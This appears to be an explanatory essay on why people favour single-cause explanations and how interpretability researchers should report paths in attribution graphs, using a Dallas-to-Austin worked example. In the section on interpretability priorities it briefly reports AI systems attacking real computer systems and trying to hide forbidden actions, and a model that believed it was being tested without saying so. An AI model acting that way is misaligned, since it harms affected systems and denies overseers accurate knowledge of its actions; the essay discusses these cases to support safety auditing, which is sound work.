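People also tend to ignore what an explanation rules out. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, distinguish "agnostic" explanations, which leave open whether other causes were present, from "atheist" ones, which deny it. They give the example of an old clock that runs slow and skips hours. Fault A causes both problems, while faults B and C each cause one. Suppose that each fault is independently present in 80% of clocks and always causes its problems:

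| How people read the explanations | Fault A | Faults B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic: other faults may be present | 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |
| Atheist: no other fault is present | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% |

The single fault is more likely than the pair on the agnostic reading, but the pair is four times more likely on the atheist reading. Across three studies, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked 982 people to compare atheist explanations, and the participants tended to judge them as if they were agnostic. The error shrank when the absence of a cause had visible consequences.

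A one-path account can mean either that the path is one mechanism among possibly several or that it is the only one. The second claim is probably rarely true, because parallel mechanisms are the norm. A reader who misses the difference could accept the second claim on evidence that supports only the first.

### Choosing among causes that all contributed

The people in these experiments mostly had to work out which causes were present, whereas the reader of a graph already knows that many causes contributed and has to choose which to mention. Psychologists call this problem causal selection. On a common view, people pick whatever differs between a case where the effect happened and a case where it did not. For example, people usually say that a spark caused a fire and don't mention the oxygen the fire also needed, because oxygen is present even when nothing burns.

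This could explain why people leave "capital" out of the Dallas story. Researchers compared the prompt about Dallas with one about Oakland, which changed the city and state but kept the word "capital". The comparison draws attention to the route through Texas, even though the right answer also depends on the route through "capital".

However, *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that people preferred a combination of factors sufficient to produce the effect over the single factor that differed between the two cases. Readers with this preference would probably want "capital" in the explanation. It may have been left out because the people who wrote the summary wanted to show the intermediate step.

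### Explanations as efficient methods

Sehl, Friedman and Denison propose that people like simple explanations because they like efficient ways of getting things done. In seven preregistered experiments with 2,820 people, participants learned about a simple and a complex way to produce an outcome, then judged which was more appealing, either as an explanation of the outcome or as a method for producing it. Their preferences were similar in both cases. They favoured the simple option when they had no statistics about the causes, but statistics on how common or reliable the causes were often weakened or reversed this preference (abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News, *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*). The researchers reason that, when describing what caused an outcome, "it is more efficient to invoke fewer causal factors" (quoted in Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS*).

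Pacer and Lombrozo found a related effect in an experiment with 117 people. The evidence always favoured two separate diseases over a shared origin by two to one, but more people chose the shared origin when it reliably caused the other diseases. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that people value such causes because these causes help them predict and change what happens.

Steering tests could encourage the same preference in interpretability research. Steering the 21 features in the hand-made Dallas diagram changes the output efficiently, even though the diagram accounts for less than a third of the influence on it. If people judge explanations as they judge methods, they may also find these features a satisfying explanation of the output, but features can be efficient for steering an output without explaining it well.

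### When people prefer more causes

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo acknowledge in their 2022 study that other researchers have found the opposite preference. Zemla and colleagues (2017), for example, asked 235 people to rate 24 real explanations of historical, legal, health and social questions from a Reddit forum. Explanations with more unexplained causes tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.64). In a second experiment, they joined two explanations of the same thing, such as two reasons why China's population was rising despite its one-child policy. Of 90 people, 75 gave the joined versions higher ratings on average than the separate ones. However, the number of steps between cause and outcome had almost no relation to the ratings, which does agree with Pacer and Lombrozo's work.

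Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make an outcome seem inevitable. In the alien experiments, a single disease already guaranteed the symptoms, so a second cause added nothing. A path that carries 12% of the influence is far from guaranteeing "Austin", so readers who know its share might want to hear about the other paths. But the word "so" in "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" makes each step sound certain, and readers who aren't told the path's share may think this chain alone guarantees the answer.

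The arrangement of the causes matters too. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, compared three arrangements in a study of 544 adults:

| What people had to explain | Preference | Closest case in the Dallas graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate effects, by one cause or two | Strongly for one cause | None, since the graph explains one output |
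| One effect, by one cause or by two that are needed together | Modestly for one cause | The routes from Dallas and "capital" |
| One effect, by one cause or by two that are each enough | For two causes | The route through Texas and the shortcut, if either is enough |

The comparison with the Dallas graph is an inference, but it weakens the case that people give one-path accounts because they generally prefer simplicity. Lombrozo's original experiments used two symptoms, the arrangement that most favours simple explanations and least resembles an attribution graph. These results suggest that when two routes lead to the same output, people would rather hear about both. However, when Liquin and Lombrozo specified and matched the probabilities, the preferences shrank, and the preference for two causes sometimes reversed.

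In *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) argue that people use two opposing rules of thumb. Before seeing the evidence, people assume a simple explanation is more likely to be true, but they also assume a complex one fits the evidence better. In one study, people thought a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease than two, but that an elf with two diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms than an elf with one. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found instead that people expected the simple explanation to fit better. In a follow-up study, they reproduced both their result and the earlier one, and traced the difference partly to the wording.

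The balance between the two rules depends on the subject. Johnson and colleagues asked people to choose between one cause and two on a scale from −5 (one cause) to 5 (two causes):

| Type of system | Causes always work | Causes sometimes fail |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | −2.76 | −2.15 |
| Biological | −2.59 | −2.15 |
| Artefacts, such as clocks and robots | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Social | −1.81 | −1.22 |

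People favoured a single cause most for physical systems in which causes always produce their effects. A language model is an artefact, but an attribution graph with fixed, additive edges may look more like a physical machine. A reader who thinks of the model as a machine of this kind might expect a simpler explanation than a reader who thinks of it as a mixture of many habits learned from text.

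People may also prefer explanations that seem about as complex as the event itself, as the title of *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* suggests. A one-word answer such as "Austin" looks simple, even though very many paths contribute to it. If readers judge the complexity of the computation by its answer, a three-step explanation will seem about right.

### How far do the results apply to researchers?

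*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps* points out that psychologists use alien diseases to keep people from relying on what they already know, and urges caution about applying the results elsewhere. Prior knowledge matters a great deal when someone reads a graph. Readers of the Dallas example already know that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital, so the chain matches how they would answer the question themselves. An experiment with invented diseases cannot measure how much this familiarity adds to the story's appeal.

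Expertise only partly protects people from this preference. The mental health practitioners neglected other causes in their own field. In Lombrozo's experiments, students who could calculate a joint probability were about as likely to choose the single disease as those who could not, unless she explicitly asked for the most likely explanation. But interpretability researchers can study a graph for hours, and their detailed reports often describe parallel routes. The results about quick judgements therefore probably apply better to people who read a summary than to those who analysed the graph.

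Researchers also write for readers with limited time. They might know that a model uses several routes and still name only one, because they can then make their point in a sentence. The psychological experiments cannot distinguish this choice from a preference for simple causes, because the participants judge explanations that someone else has written.

### An experiment that would settle it

To test this directly, researchers could show people attribution graphs in which each path's share of the influence is known, and ask them to explain the output. The graphs should use unfamiliar facts, so that no chain seems right just because people already know it. The strongest path would carry 60% of the influence in some graphs and 12% in others. If people were as likely to name only that path at 12% as at 60%, their explanations would not reflect its strength.

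Each graph would also contain one other contribution of a fixed size, such as 20%. The experimenters would vary whether it had a label and whether it started at the same source as the main chain. In terms of the Dallas graph, the four versions would be:

| | Starts at "Dallas" | Starts somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Has a label | A feature for "location" | The word "capital" |
| Has no label | A feature that nobody has labelled | An error node |

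People should omit the contributions in the right-hand column more often if they avoid unexplained causes, and those in the bottom row if they leave out things they cannot name. Error nodes belong to both groups, so existing graphs cannot separate the two explanations. The experimenters could also vary the length of the main chain while keeping its share constant, to check whether long and short chains appeal equally.

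Half the participants would estimate the main path's share before writing their explanation, and half afterwards with the graph out of sight. For a fair comparison, the first group would also have to work from memory after the same delay. Higher estimates in the second group would then suggest that committing to a story distorts memory, as it did with the aliens. Some participants would see path shares printed on the graph, and others would see only edge weights. If printing the shares made one-path accounts rarer when the main path was weak, the difficulty of the arithmetic would be part of the reason people give such accounts.

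The participants should include interpretability researchers and students with some training. If each person saw one graph, the experiment would need about 93 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one-path accounts from 50% to 70%. There may not be enough experienced researchers for that, so each would have to read several graphs.

Finally, the experimenters should ask researchers for both a one-sentence explanation and one of any length, in random order. If researchers name several paths in the open-ended explanation but only one in the single sentence, the format is responsible for the one-path account. If they name only one weak path even in the open-ended explanation, where they can see its share, a preference for simple causes is the more likely reason.

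## When is it right to name only the strongest path, and how should the claim be worded?

Naming only one path is reasonable when that path answers the reader's question, when the account is a hypothesis to test, or when knowing that path is enough to predict or change the behaviour that matters. Every explanation leaves out some causes. The omission becomes an error when the wording leads readers to think that those causes don't exist or don't matter.

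### Why a good explanation can leave causes out

Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts with a famine in India. A farmer may explain it by the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing enough food. Both can be right because they are making different comparisons. The drought explains why there is a famine this year and not in other years, and the lack of stored food explains why it happened in India and not in other countries. Philosophers call the alternative in such a comparison the foil.

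On Lipton's account, a cause explains why one thing happened instead of another if it made the difference between them. If only Smith had untreated syphilis, that explains why he developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, and Jones did not. If Jones had it too, it doesn't explain the difference, even though it is still a cause of Smith's paresis. Such an explanation can therefore leave out a real and necessary cause if both cases share it.

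Another defence of selective accounts comes from idealisation, which means deliberately treating something false as true, such as assuming a slope has no friction. Many of the best scientific explanations do this. Potochnik argues in *Abandoning Veritism* that philosophers should emphasise how such departures from the truth help people explain and understand things, and that those who think explanations must be true should have to show why these contributions don't matter.

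If this is right, an account that treats the other paths as absent could still be a good explanation. But a student who ignores friction usually knows it exists and can add it back when it matters, whereas someone who reads "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" may not know that other paths were left out.

### How one path can explain a whole gap

Suppose two paths contribute to the answer on the Dallas prompt. Path A, through Texas, adds 2 to the logit of "Austin" and nothing to the logit of "Sacramento". Path B, through "say a capital", adds 3 to both. Path A supplies 2 of the 5 points that "Austin" receives, or 40%, but it supplies all of the 5 − 3 = 2 points by which "Austin" leads "Sacramento".

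Contrastive attribution divides up the lead instead of the logit. If *c*<sub>p</sub> is what path *p* adds to an answer's logit, its contribution to the gap is:

*g*<sub>p</sub> = *c*<sub>p</sub>(Austin) − *c*<sub>p</sub>(Sacramento)

This gives 2 − 0 = 2 for path A and 3 − 3 = 0 for path B. The result depends on the foil, as a third city shows:

| | Austin | Sacramento | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
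| Path A, through Texas | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Path B, through "say a capital" | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Lead of "Austin" over this city | | 2, all from A | 3, all from B |

In this example, "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin" fully explains why the model answered Austin rather than Sacramento. It only partly explains why the model answered Austin, and it doesn't explain why the model answered Austin rather than Houston.

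Path B still affects the output. Suppose "the" has a logit of 4 with or without path B. The intact model outputs "Austin", which has a logit of 5. Without path B, "Austin" drops to 2 and is still two points ahead of "Sacramento", but the model now outputs "the". Someone who had explained only the contrast between the two capitals would not have expected this change.

A contrast can also have several causes that work against each other, a problem that Lipton raises but leaves open. In one of Lipton's examples, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains his choice only if Oxford did not invite him too. In the Dallas example, suppose a third path adds 1.5 to "Sacramento" alone. The lead of "Austin" then shrinks to 0.5, and path A's contribution of 2 is 400% of that lead. It would be clearer to report that path A adds 2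 in favour of "Austin" and another path adds 1.5 in favour of "Sacramento" than to report the percentage.

Researchers also need to subtract a path's contributions to the two logits before converting them to shares. Path B adds the same amount to both logits, so it has no effect on the gap between them. That amount is 60% of the logit of "Austin" and 100% of the logit of "Sacramento", so subtracting the shares would wrongly give Path B −40% of the gap.

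### Contrasts in real failures

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to investigate wrong answers by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the model's first wrong token and an alternative that would have led it toward a correct answer. They then traced the difference between the two tokens' logits back through the model.

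Their method is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation and does not use transcoders. It starts with the gap and works backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn. Each node in the resulting graph holds the model's entire activity at one layer and one token position. This makes the method practical for prompts of over 12,000 tokens, but the graph can't separate features within a node.

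Tan and colleagues compared the wrong token with an alternative, and required that the alternative lead to a correct answer and that the wrong token be ahead by more than one logit. Only 41% of the failures in mathematics met their conditions, and between 17% and 21% of those in coding, following instructions and operating software tools. Except in coding, they most often excluded a failure because they could not find a suitable alternative. Many failures may have no single token that the model should have chosen instead.

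Once they had a contrast, they could often find a likely cause. On every benchmark except mathematics, scores for the words of the prompt were usually enough to suggest one. The most common problem was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. For example, when a prompt banned commas, the word "commas" did not count against writing one in the smallest model, but it did in a larger model. Many of the mathematical errors remained unexplained even with a graph. In one, the model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175<sup>20</sup> after "1.4" and preferred 0 to the correct digit, 1.

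In 60 failures, masking the highest-scoring prompt tokens always moved the model away from the wrong token, and it took only 1.7 tokens on average. Yet the ten highest-scoring tokens held only about 52% of the total attribution. These results support naming a few tokens when explaining how to change the output, but not claiming that the rest of the prompt had no influence. Moving away from one wrong token also doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

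The choice of foil also made some difference, but the main conclusions were fairly stable. When the team tried three other plausible foils for each of 12 failures, an average of 7.5 of the ten words that most favoured the error stayed the same.

Their main example graph shows what a simplified figure can leave out. The prompt asked the model to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First", the next word of the prompt, instead of opening the brackets. At layer 16, the score for the bracket token rose from 6.72 to 14.0 and overtook the score for "First". Later layers shifted the difference back towards "First", which finished 5.25 logits ahead.

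The main figure omits minor layers and weak edges to avoid clutter. An appendix restores many of them, but not the weakest edges. This is sensible because readers can check whether the restored parts change the explanation. Even the simpler figure shows two competing contributions, so a caption that mentioned only the winning one would leave out the substantial support for the bracket token.

Readers may also disagree about whether a graph explains a failure. Two annotators sorted the failures by whether the word scores, the graph or neither explained them. They agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, before discussing their criteria, and on 88% of the coding cases afterward.

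### When a partial account is enough

An attribution graph can be useful even if it only suggests what to test. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues distinguish methods that test a specific idea from methods that help researchers come up with one. They put attribution graphs in the second group, because mechanisms inside models are often surprising and hard to guess. A researcher who writes "the graph suggests a route through Texas, which we tested as follows" can reasonably mention only that route, since the strongest path is usually a good place to start investigating.

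A partial account may also be enough for a practical task. The features in the hand-made Dallas diagram carried less than a third of the influence on the output, but they could redirect most of the answers to Austin. An engineer who only wants to redirect answers of this kind has little reason to trace the rest.

Interpretability teams have been moving towards practical aims of this sort. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) reported that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December. For years, the Anthropic team's main aim had been to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the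 parts interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Models now do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

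*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to translate a model's internal activity into text without tracing a complete mechanism. The researchers trained one copy of a model to describe an activity pattern in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked the findings with independent methods. The descriptions don't show how the belief arose, but auditors can use them to decide where to look.

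This shift strengthens the case for partial accounts, but it also makes careless wording more harmful. Lindsey wants interpretability to help find the root causes of unwanted behaviour and explain them to the public. An investigator might correctly identify one thing that made a model attack a system rather than stop. If the public report describes it as *the* cause, people may fix that one thing and assume the problem is gone.

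### When one path is not enough

A one-path account is a poor basis for predicting what a model will do after an edit. In the earlier worked example, the chain carries 12% of the influence on "Austin". Dallas contributes 35 percentage points in total, and 14 of those bypass Texas. A reader who knew only the chain might wrongly expect that deleting the Texas features would cut Dallas off from the answer. The rest of the model may also respond to the edit in ways the original graph cannot show.

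Changing the model's weights is harder still. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that transcoders have a different mathematical form from the layers they imitate, so it is hard to turn an account based on them into a precise edit with predictable effects. This is partly why they split up the model's own weights instead. As a proof of concept, they used the resulting pieces to edit by hand how their small model predicts emotions.

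One path also can't rule out a hidden influence. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model acted as it did because it believed it was being tested. In the graph, paths from features for this belief carry 3% of the influence on the output, and error nodes carry 28%. If all of the error came from the same belief, its true share would be 31%, and fixed attention patterns could hide even more. The auditor can therefore report only that the labelled features had a small influence, since the belief itself may have had a larger one.

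An account of one prompt may not apply to others either. Tan and colleagues examined how the score behind the wrong token built up from layer to layer in 57 failures, and found no clearly separate types. They also switched on the model's written reasoning for 21 instruction-following failures. The explanation stayed the same in 16, but in four others the reasoning led the model to fail at a different point, so the researchers had to compare different tokens.

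To describe a general mechanism, researchers need to find what many graphs have in common. Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging the graphs of related prompts, or training replacement models that preserve the relationships between inputs.

### A procedure for reporting a path

The following steps go from the question to the published diagram. Unless otherwise noted, the figures come from the worked example with the 12% chain. A bad result limits what researchers can claim, but it doesn't require them to abandon the account.

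1. Name the contrast. Write down whether the account answers "why Austin?", "why Austin rather than Sacramento?" or something else, and calculate the path's contribution to that gap. A bad result is a contribution close to zero, or one that disappears when another reasonable foil replaces the first. If there is no sensible foil, the account has to explain the whole output, and the path's share of the gap is not available as a defence.

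2. State the path's share and the unit. "The chain carries 12% of the influence on the output, counting Texas and 'say Austin' as one feature each" is clear. "Texas carries 35%" describes every path through a node and says little about the chain. It is a bad sign if the share is small or if another path has nearly the same share. The report should then name the rival too.

3. State the error share. Errors carry 28% in the example, more than twice as much as the chain. This is a bad result because the unexplained part could contain a stronger route. It is also worth checking where the errors enter. A large error at the Texas step, for instance, would leave open what activated the Texas features.

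4. Repeat the analysis at several pruning thresholds, such as 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% of the summed node influence. Count deleted nodes as error each time, so that pruning cannot raise the chain's share from 12% to 29%. The chain should remain the best candidate as more nodes return. If a stronger route appears at 90%, the researcher chose the original path partly because pruning had removed its rival.

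5. Ablate the path, then everything else. For the first test, remove only the contribution that travels along the path, at its normal strength, and let the other routes from Dallas continue. If the answer doesn't change, the path may be weak or other parts may have compensated. For the second, keep the path and disable the rest by several methods. A wrong answer is a bad result, and so is a correct answer with much higher confidence than the intact model had, because the test may have removed competing routes.

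6. Check related prompts. Change the city, reword the question and include prompts that the model gets wrong. Decide on the prompts before looking at their graphs, and report how many contain the path and what share it has in each. If the path appears only with the original wording, the account applies to one prompt. If it is just as strong when the model answers wrongly, it cannot explain on its own why the model gets the answer right.

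7. Draw the remainder as a labelled box. The diagram should show the chain at 12%, with a separate box for the other 88%: 60% from other paths that start at tokens or features and 28% from errors. A remainder larger than everything else in the diagram is a bad result. In that case, the researcher should draw more of the graph. Adding the other three paths from Dallas would bring the visible share to 35%.

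The first four steps and the last add little work because they need only the graph and some arithmetic. The ablations take more effort, but a researcher who skips them can still publish the path as a hypothesis. Testing related prompts matters most when the account describes what a model does in general.

### Rewriting a caption

Suppose a diagram of the worked example has the caption "The model works out that Dallas is in Texas, and this is why it answers Austin." Each version below makes a claim at one of the four levels, from the existence of a path to its being the mechanism:

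| Level | Rewritten caption | What the researcher needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | "One path to 'Austin' runs from Dallas through Texas and 'say Austin'. Three other paths from Dallas also lead there." | The graph, and an intervention that confirms the path in the original model |
| 2. Share | "The path from Dallas through Texas and 'say Austin' carries 12% of the influence on 'Austin' in the full graph. Other paths carry 60%, and error nodes carry 28%." | Unsigned path strengths, calculated before pruning |
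| 3. Sufficiency | "With the contributions that make up the other 88% of the influence switched off, this path still makes 'Austin' the top answer." | A successful test with several ablation methods |
| 4. Mechanism | "This path is one of several contributions to 'Austin'. It carries 12% of the influence, so it is not the whole mechanism." | The path's share, which is already enough to reject the stronger claim |

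The sufficiency caption is only a template, since the worked example includes no ablations. Without a successful test, the researcher should use the caption about the path's share instead. The mechanism caption withdraws the original claim, because finding a path with 12% of the influence doesn't show that little else matters. Even if a path had 90%, the researcher would need to run the removal tests successfully and search for rivals before calling it the mechanism.

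A claim about the difference between two outputs can be stronger. In the simpler example with paths A and B, a researcher could write, "The path through Texas accounts for all of Austin's lead over Sacramento, and for 40% of what the two paths add to Austin." Including the 40% keeps readers from concluding that the Texas path also accounts for everything the two paths add to Austin.

When a headline or one-line summary has no room for numbers, its wording can still show that other paths exist. "A path" is better than "the path", which suggests that there is only one, and "contributes to" is safer than "is why". For example, the line could read, "One route from Dallas to 'Austin' runs through Texas."
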